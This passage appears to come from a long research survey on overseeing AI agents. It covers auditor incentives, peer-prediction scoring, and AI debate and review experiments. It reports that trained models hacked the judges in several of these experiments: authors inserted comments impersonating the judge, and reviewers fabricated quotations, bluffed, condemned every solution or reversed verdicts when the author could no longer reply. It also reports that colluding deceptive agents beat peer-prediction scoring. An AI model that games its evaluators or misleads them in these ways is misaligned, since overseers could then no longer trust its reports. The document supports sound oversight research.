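A field experiment with human auditors provides better evidence. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because the plants chose and paid their auditors, an auditor who reported violations risked losing business. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

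*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The fees in the table come from *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research center J-PAL.

| | Usual system | New system | What the change affects |
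|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random | Independence |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool | Independence and reward |
| Re-checks | None | 20% of readings, unannounced | Chance of detection |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year | Reward |

Under the usual system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

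No auditor competed with another or earned a bounty for catching a plant in violation. But the experiment made auditors independent and changed their rewards at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved their reports further in the second year. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The Gujarat results are therefore good evidence for independent review backed by re-checks, but weaker evidence for independence alone.

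A collective of AI agents would recreate Gujarat's old system if authors could choose their reviewers, or if a reviewer got more work when authors liked its reports. The principal can easily change both rules. Re-checks are harder, because somebody has to be able to find the right answer. The penalty for a false report must also be large. If a false report gains a reviewer 1 point and the principal re-checks 20% of reports, the penalty when caught must exceed 5 points. Duflo and colleagues note that re-checks can replace the planted faults that Rahman proposed. Unlike planted faults, re-checks test the reviewer on real work.

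### Scoring one reviewer against another

If nobody can re-check the work, the principal might still compare two reviewers' reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how well it predicts another reviewer's report.

In their example, adapted here to reviews of work, half of all pieces are good. A reviewer gets a favorable impression of 85% of the good pieces and 45% of the bad ones, or 65% overall. A reviewer with a favorable impression should expect a 71% chance that a second reviewer's impression will also be favorable. For a reviewer with an unfavorable impression, that chance is still 54%, because the first impression may be wrong.

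Rewarding reviewers only for agreeing would encourage lying here. A reviewer with an unfavorable impression would expect a higher reward for reporting a favorable one, since the second reviewer will probably give a favorable report.

Under peer prediction, the principal uses each report to forecast the second reviewer's report. If the first report is favorable, the forecast gives a 71% chance that the second will be favorable. If the first is unfavorable, that chance is 54%. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The table shows the average scores if the second reviewer is honest.

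| First reviewer's impression | Score for reporting "favorable" | Score for reporting "unfavorable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Unfavorable | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The honest report scores better in both rows. If each reviewer expects the other to be honest, neither gains by lying, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. The principal needs to know the probabilities in the example, but not which pieces are good.

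Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. Suppose the second reviewer always reports "favorable" without reading anything. The first reviewer then scores −0.34 for reporting "favorable" and −0.62 for reporting "unfavorable", so it should always report "favorable" too. Both reviewers then score higher than they would by being honest, which averages −0.63. Always reporting "unfavorable" is also an equilibrium, but it scores −0.78, which is worse than honesty.

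*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) confirms that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest reward, and gives a modified scheme in which it is. This removes the incentive to switch from honesty to a better-rewarded equilibrium, but equilibria in which all reviewers give the same uninformative report may remain. In the related scheme of *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a reviewer who departs from such a shared report matches no one and receives no reward.

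Peer prediction is also a poor substitute for re-checks when the principal can re-check some of the work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares spot checks alone with schemes that combine spot checks and peer prediction. Under natural conditions, spot checks alone make honesty the best choice with less checking than the combined schemes need to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward.

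### Peer prediction with language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule that gives no reward for uninformative reports. Several models review another model's answers and judge whether they are correct. The rule splits each batch of questions in half. Within each half, for each pair of reviewers, it counts how often both said "correct" (*a*), only the first did (*b*), only the second did (*c*), and neither did (*d*). It then calculates *ad* − *bc* for each half and multiplies the two results.

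Suppose each half has four questions, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, and both reviewers judge them all correctly. Each half gives 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the reward is 16. If one reviewer says "correct" every time, *c* and *d* are both zero, so the reward is zero. If one reviewer instead reverses every verdict, each half gives −4 and the reward is still 16. The rule rewards information about the answers even when the verdicts are reversed, so the principal has to know whether a reviewer's "correct" means right or wrong.

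Chen and colleagues tested three reviewers of about 7 billion parameters each. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their majority vote was right 70.7% of the time after the procedure, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. The best single reviewer scored 62.7% before the procedure. On the much harder GPQA test, the vote was right only 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

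The guarantee assumes that, given the right answer, the reviewers' errors are independent. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by running the models separately, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. For example, if two reviewers both prefer confident prose, reports based on how confident the prose sounds will predict each other well and earn a reward.

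*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extended the method to long written answers. A small scoring model estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent's reward is the increase in log probability.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than chance at recognizing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the scorer. They suggest that a weak scorer depends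 more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more.

The method was much less reliable outside technical subjects. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities. The method can also fail when several agents deceive together. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive agents earned more than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller scorer, honest agents still earned more at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. This matters if the reviewers are copies of one model, because a dishonest habit would appear in all of them.

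### Why many checkers may check less

Adding independent reviewers can also make each one less careful. *Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when several agents are responsible for the same outcome, so each can leave it to the others. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute. Either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. The paper links this to the *bystander effect*, in which each witness to something bad waits for somebody else to intervene. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

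A simple game shows how this can happen even when every reviewer wants the work to be good. Suppose a reviewer loses 1 point by reading a piece, and every reviewer loses 4 points if nobody catches its fault. Any one reader will catch it. A lone reviewer will always read. In a group, a reviewer gains by reading only if there is more than a 25% chance that nobody else will. The table shows the equilibrium in which all reviewers behave alike and decide independently.

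| Number of reviewers | Chance that each one reads | Chance that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

The game also has equilibria in which one reviewer always reads and the others never do. If the principal names a responsible reviewer, everybody knows which one to expect, and that reviewer has a reason to read because nobody else will. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), whose experiments appear in a later section, also supports giving one agent clear authority over the outcome.

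Naming one reviewer is enough only if that reviewer rarely misses anything. Otherwise the principal needs several readings, and *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that some shared responsibility is unavoidable when agents decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully. In the Gujarat system, the re-check tested the auditor's own report, so the auditor could not count on it to correct careless work without consequences. This suggests that a principal could limit the harm from shared responsibility by scoring each AI reviewer separately on what it missed.

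### What a neutral reviewer gains by looking hard

Defenders of rivalry reply that a reviewer with no stake in the result has little reason to look for faults. Miller and colleagues recognize this problem. On the discussion site Slashdot, where moderators earned points for rating comments, staff noticed ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments.

Peer prediction can reward effort, but the incentive may be small. In the example above, if the second reviewer is honest, reading the work and reporting honestly scores only 0.024 points more on average than reporting "favorable" without reading. If reading costs $1, the principal has to pay more than $41 per point to make reading worthwhile. The reviewer's pay would then vary by up to about $37, depending on what the second reviewer reports.

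An AI agent may read carefully without a reward, simply because it was instructed to. But training that gives the same reward whatever the agent finds will not make it better at finding faults. If the training also penalizes long reviews, the agent may learn to skim.

Paying for accuracy helps less when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of pieces are faulty and the reviewer earns $1 for each correct verdict. Passing everything earns 95 cents per piece and perfect reviewing earns $1, so careful reading adds at most 5 cents. A rival who earned a bounty for each fault would have a stronger reason to look. The principal can give a neutral reviewer a similar incentive by paying much more for catching a rare fault than for passing a sound piece, as Rahman's payments do. Unlike a rival paid for every alarm the judge upholds, this reviewer loses money by condemning sound work, even if it could persuade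 a judge to agree. But to pay the reviewer this way, the principal has to know the truth about at least some of the pieces, through re-checks or planted faults.

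## Does a trained contest inform the judge or mislead it?

Debate is less demanding for a principal than re-checks or planted faults because it requires only a judge's verdict, not the truth about any piece of work. But an agent trained to win will learn whatever persuades the judge, which can be good evidence or bluster. In the training experiments of 2026, agents learned both, often in the same run.

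### Debate before training

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long passages, but one or two turns of debate did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Their judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalize lies heavily. Skilled human debaters helped the judge, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

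Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger models as debaters and hid the text from the judges. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Debate's advantage mostly disappeared when there was no hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that model judges that saw a debate did not consistently beat judges that answered the question without one.

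These experiments did not train the debaters to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to make judges more accurate by training debaters to win, after an earlier attempt had failed. But they assigned each debater a side, so half the time they trained the model to defend a wrong answer. Their experiment therefore could not test whether debaters who choose their own answers learn to choose true ones.

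### Training against a fixed judge

The 2026 adversarial review experiment by Kenton and colleagues, described earlier, does test this. A weaker model acts as judge, and its eight votes determine how the reward is split between a solution's author and its reviewer. The solutions are to competition mathematics problems. The judge is frozen (training never changes it) and can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

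The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the author. One had the same judge but no reviewer, and the other replaced the judge with the right answers. Otherwise, the researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

To track how well the judge was doing, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let TN be the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. Then

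MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts carry no information, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows three invented judges who each see 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
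| Fooled by the author | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the reviewer | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 48% | 0.21 |

A judge who accepted everything would still be correct 70% of the time, so accuracy alone may not reveal that a judge has stopped evaluating what it accepts. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls when either player fools the judge.

Without a reviewer, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. The author had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

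With a reviewer, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the MCC held steady for much longer. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three runs without a reviewer and one with the right answers. They put the chance that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Accuracy also did not collapse after the peak, which is the more useful result because, on a task with no known answers, a principal cannot see accuracy start to fall and stop training in time.

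The reviewer apparently had to learn along with the author. Preliminary runs with a frozen reviewer did about as badly as runs with no reviewer, or worse. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no need for this in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, where they imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts.

Kenton and colleagues also found a possible reason why judge hacking is so common. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the author's reward carried over fairly well to new problems, but gains from training on the right answers carried over much less. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. So a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach an author a trick that works on the others too.

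The opponent's contribution may be simpler than the theory of debate implies. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improves on the 2018 pixel game by adding consultancy as a comparison. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. But debate barely beat a method with no debaters, which combined the judge's verdicts on many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mostly to limit how far an agent could exploit the judge, rather than help the judge with problems it couldn't solve alone. When the judges trained too, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

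### What the reviewer learned

Debate made the author fool the judge less badly, but it did not produce a very good reviewer. With the standard judge, the reviewer learned to point out steps the author had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex, which won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the reviewer often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

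Kenton and colleagues report that the cap on the length of critiques also mattered for the author, whose accuracy collapsed without it. Even with the cap, the reviewer used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its answers under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The reviewer now relied mainly on bluffing. It fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway.

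Letting the author reply undid much of the damage. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's had without one but declined about as slowly, and the author became almost as accurate as it had with the standard judge. A rebuttal brought no benefit with the standard judge, which supports the idea that a longer exchange helps most when the judge can do least alone. But the author's rebuttals were not entirely honest argument either, since it also began using bold type, capitals and accusations.

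In a separate experiment, a reviewer rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it reasonably well, so ignorance doesn't explain the reviewer's behavior. When the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the reviewer improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either way, the result is some evidence against the claim that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, because the model could learn to recognize the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

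### A reviewer that rejected everything

The reviewer did more harm in a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained one model as both author and reviewer on mathematics problems, with a fixed judge. In the longer version of their game, the author proposes a solution, the reviewer criticizes it, the author replies, and the reviewer has the last word.

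The author became more accurate. With a weak judge, it did better than an author with no opponent and worse than one trained on the right answers. But the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The reviewer had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the author in its first turn, then reverse itself in its last, when the author could no longer answer. With a stronger judge, the same decline was slower and milder.

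The author could still improve because training compares its attempts with each other. Wells and colleagues had the author try each problem eight times and scored each attempt against the average of the eight. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong. A good judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.55, and right answers average 0.35 above that. A judge under the reviewer's influence accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the average reward falls to 0.125, but right answers still average 0.075 above it. The training signal is weaker and noisier, but it still favors right answers. It would vanish only if the judge rejected right and wrong answers equally often.

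The principal could not use this judge to decide which solutions to accept, though, because it would reject 80% of the right ones.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3 30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained Qwen3 30B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
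| Reviewer's limit per turn | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Last word | Reviewer, or author if there is a rebuttal | Reviewer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the two experiments used different problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning artificially because it could already solve most of the problems. Critique length and who speaks last probably matter too, since Kenton and colleagues got much worse results without a word limit and, with their weakened judge, better results when the author spoke last. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they first appear to. In both, the author improved and, when the judge was weak, the reviewer learned to bluff.

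Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the reviewer when the author can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust contest or only expose subtler failures. Their main comparison comes from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the author alone.

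Following the theory closely may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

### Human judges and model judges

Both training experiments used models as judges. People have different weaknesses from models. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, and asked each person for a verdict before and after the debate.

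| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Consultancy barely changed human accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but it made people more confident.

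The result for people is encouraging but modest. Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, and judges who heard a debate were still wrong more than four times in ten. The final gap between debate and consultancy is about nine points, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each group. Judges' confidence did help predict their accuracy. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61% of verdicts were correct, rising to 74% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A principal could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

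The table also doesn't compare people and models fairly, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they too started near 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9% but did little for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), similarly reports that untrained critics helped only when they could classify answers better than the judge.

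Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade, which might have made them more dangerous to human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closer to testing this. They produced 68 debates about detective stories, each between one model accusing the culprit and another accusing an innocent suspect. In most of them, one side used a manipulative style:

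- It framed the case early so that later evidence would count for less.
- It used logical fallacies.
- It used needless jargon.
- It argued at greater length.

The honest side used manipulation in half of these debates and the dishonest side in the other half. Across 369 human judges, manipulation moved verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An honest debater who would otherwise win 55% of the time would win only about 46% if the opponent alone used manipulation. The experiment was too small to show which manipulative styles work. Liu and colleagues also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. This selection makes the effect larger than it would be for arbitrary rhetoric, but it also resembles training, which keeps whatever sways the judge.

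*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as other ways people can introduce consistent errors into training.

### Juries and shared mistakes

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

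Diversity matters because a majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the jurors share. If each juror is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. On a question where a shared bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, those majorities are right 35% and 29% of the time, so a larger jury is wrong more often.

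Carro and colleagues tested juries with people and with models. Voting helped people most. When the researchers weighted each vote by the juror's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Discussion among the jurors added nothing to the gain from the debate.

For models, no form of jury significantly raised accuracy over the whole procedure, and seven jurors did no better than three. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to conform during discussion. In three-member juries, a lone juror with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. When the jurors were different models, those figures were 19% and 26%. In seven-member juries of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas among copies it fell slightly. The juries of different models also had different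 assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the benefit. Still, a principal has little reason to pay for a jury of identical models.

The debaters here argued for fixed statements and could not look for questions the jury was likely to get wrong, but trained debaters could. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, explains why a low error rate on ordinary questions gives little protection. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face. If trained debaters reduce half of their disputes to questions in that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time.

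The post proposes letting the reviewer overrule the judge on a small share of questions. The author can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on any such share. An author with many independent pieces of evidence might have such an argument, but one whose case depends on a single judgment would not. The principal also has to decide whether to measure the share among ordinary questions or among the strange ones that trained debaters produce. The remedy protects against errors only if they are rare in the chosen set.

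### Accurate authors and dishonest reviewers

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. measured whether the author's final answer was right, but not whether either agent believed what it asserted. Their transcripts suggest that debate training can make one role more accurate and the other less honest.

Kenton and colleagues accept this. They intend to use only the author's first answer after training, and they compare the reviewer to a defense attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the reviewer may lie as long as the author learns to give correct answers. This makes sense for a principal who wants a well-trained author, but it doesn't help one who wants agents to review each other's work after training, because that principal also relies on the reviewer's reports.

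The principal also can't simply discard the reviewer, because the author and reviewer share one set of weights in both experiments. The author that the principal keeps is therefore also the model that learned to invent quotations. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to improve behavior indirectly. A model rewarded for cheating in training may become more inclined to cheat in general, and debate should catch some of that cheating before it is rewarded. By the same reasoning, rewarding the reviewer's bluffs could make the shared model more inclined to mislead. Kenton and colleagues leave tests of deception to future work.

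In one test, Kenton and colleagues made the author agent dishonest from the start by instructing it to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed the instruction to the judge. During training it came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an author with normal instructions. This happened with and without a reviewer, but the judge's verdicts held up better with one. The author probably came to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

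Training did not make the reviewer honest in the same way. With the weakened judge, a reviewer instructed to produce wrong verdicts kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because they fooled the judge. The reward overrode bad instructions only where honesty scored better. Dishonesty that comes from an instruction is also mild, as Kenton and colleagues note, and a goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

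### From mathematics to harder tasks

Competition mathematics suits these experiments because every problem has one right answer, which lets researchers see when reward and accuracy diverge. But it also makes judging easier than it would often be in practice. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could solve most of the problems, so it could check many of the reviewer's claims. A principal needs debate most for work such as open-ended research or a coding agent's long record of actions, where the judge can't produce its own answer and may have no agreed standard for a good one. Persuasion should be harder to tell from sound reasoning in such work. The mathematics experiments came closest to these conditions when they used a weakened judge, which led to the bluffing.

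In one respect, mathematics may make debate look worse than it is. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Even after a reviewer found a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem again. In many practical reviews, finding a serious flaw would be enough to settle the dispute.

The judge and debaters in the main experiment also came from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues think people supervising a much more capable system might see different failures, although a developer who uses last year's model to judge this year's would have a setup similar to theirs. Wells and colleagues expect that developers may use their most capable models as judges. Those judges would be harder to bluff, but developers could trust them only on disputes that people can settle well enough to train and test the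 judges.

For tasks with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small author, reviewer and judge, and treating the verdicts of a much stronger model, which takes no part in the training, as correct. A growing gap between the small judge's verdicts and the stronger model's would be a sign of judge hacking, though the test would miss any weakness that both share.

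## Is it the opposition or the second look that catches errors?

A rival gives the principal a second reader that benefits from the author's mistakes. Most of the experiments described so far added the second reading and the opposition together, so they cannot show which one helped. To separate them, researchers have to keep the second reader and remove its stake in winning. Several experiments with untrained agents come close to this.

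### A reviewer with nothing to win

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a setup in which one agent, the author, solves a problem and another, the reviewer, decides whether it agrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues call this debate, but neither agent has to defend a view it doesn't hold, both can win, and no training rewards them for winning. They compare it with a consultancy, in which the author defends its own solution and there is no reviewer. The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of a second look.

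The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. The judges' score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked something out for itself instead of just summarizing what the agents said.

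| Author and reviewer | Judge | Task | Points gained with a reviewer | Judge checked, no reviewer | Judge checked, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
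| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the reviewer was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the reviewer was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a reviewer's opinion to rely on. Since the better reviewers always came with judges that checked their objections, these five pairings can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable. Still, a principal can measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a reviewer.

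Where the reviewer helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. When the reviewer was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution. The trained reviewers in the previous section made the opposite mistake and learned to condemn good solutions. This suggests that their many false alarms came from the reward for winning, not from a general problem with AI reviewers.

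Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the reviewer's first response gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole exchange. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain either, at least in programming, where replacing the reviewer with a second consultant did not produce the same gain.

Rebuttals may matter more after the reviewer has been trained. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge needed to hear the author's reply, but the reviewer had learned to bluff. An untrained reviewer gives the author less to correct.

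### The same models, told to cooperate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, more directly varied whether the models competed. They showed two models a response from an older model and asked whether it contained an error. In the competitive version, each model argued for an assigned verdict. In the collaborative version, each model criticized the other's reasoning and tried to fill in what the other had missed. A copy of one of the two models then gave the final verdict. As a baseline, both models answered separately, and a random choice settled any disagreement.

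Collaboration outscored competition with every pair of models, but the main score weighted missed faults more heavily than false alarms. Chen and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B imply the rates below, which are averaged over three tasks. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and GPT-4 generated the responses.

| Method | Faulty responses found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 88% | 65% |
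| Both models, answering separately | 87% | 65% |
| Both models, competing | 55% | 70% |
| Both models, collaborating | 95% | 64% |

Competition made the judge miss many faults. Collaborating models found more faults than one model alone, but their flags were no more reliable. In one task, the collaborating pair found every faulty response, but more than a third of its flags were false. A judge that flagged everything would also find every fault, so the large difference between competition and collaboration comes mostly from how readily the judge flagged responses.

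The choice of judge mattered almost as much as whether the models competed. With Llama as the judge, the same two models found 86% of the faulty responses while competing. The collaborating agents also had to name one way their own claim might fail and say how confident they were, which may explain some of their advantage.

The transcripts show that an instruction to win, without any training, can lead competing agents to misread the task's requirements in their own favor, make overconfident claims and draw the judge's attention to side issues.

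Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used harder questions and much weaker judges. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and one was right. In debate, each model had to keep its answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer.

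| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose between the two answers. Two separate opinions were more useful than a debate between the same two models. But collaboration did no better than always trusting the stronger model, which a principal could do if they knew which model was stronger. Debate also had a small advantage of about three points when Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges.

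Collaboration can deprive the principal of a warning that an answer may be wrong, which these averages don't show. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. In more than a third of the cases, they agreed on the wrong answer. Their original disagreement would have shown the principal that one of them was wrong, but that sign was gone once they agreed. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. To a principal who sees only the outcome, two colluding agents would look the same as two that had settled their differences.

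### What the "team of rivals" tested

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built a working financial analysis product made up of more than 50 specialized agents. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and writes criteria for the result in advance, and the user approves the plan. Executors write and run the code. Critics check the output against the criteria, and any critic can veto it and send it back. No agent can approve its own work, and the critics run on models from different companies than the executors do.

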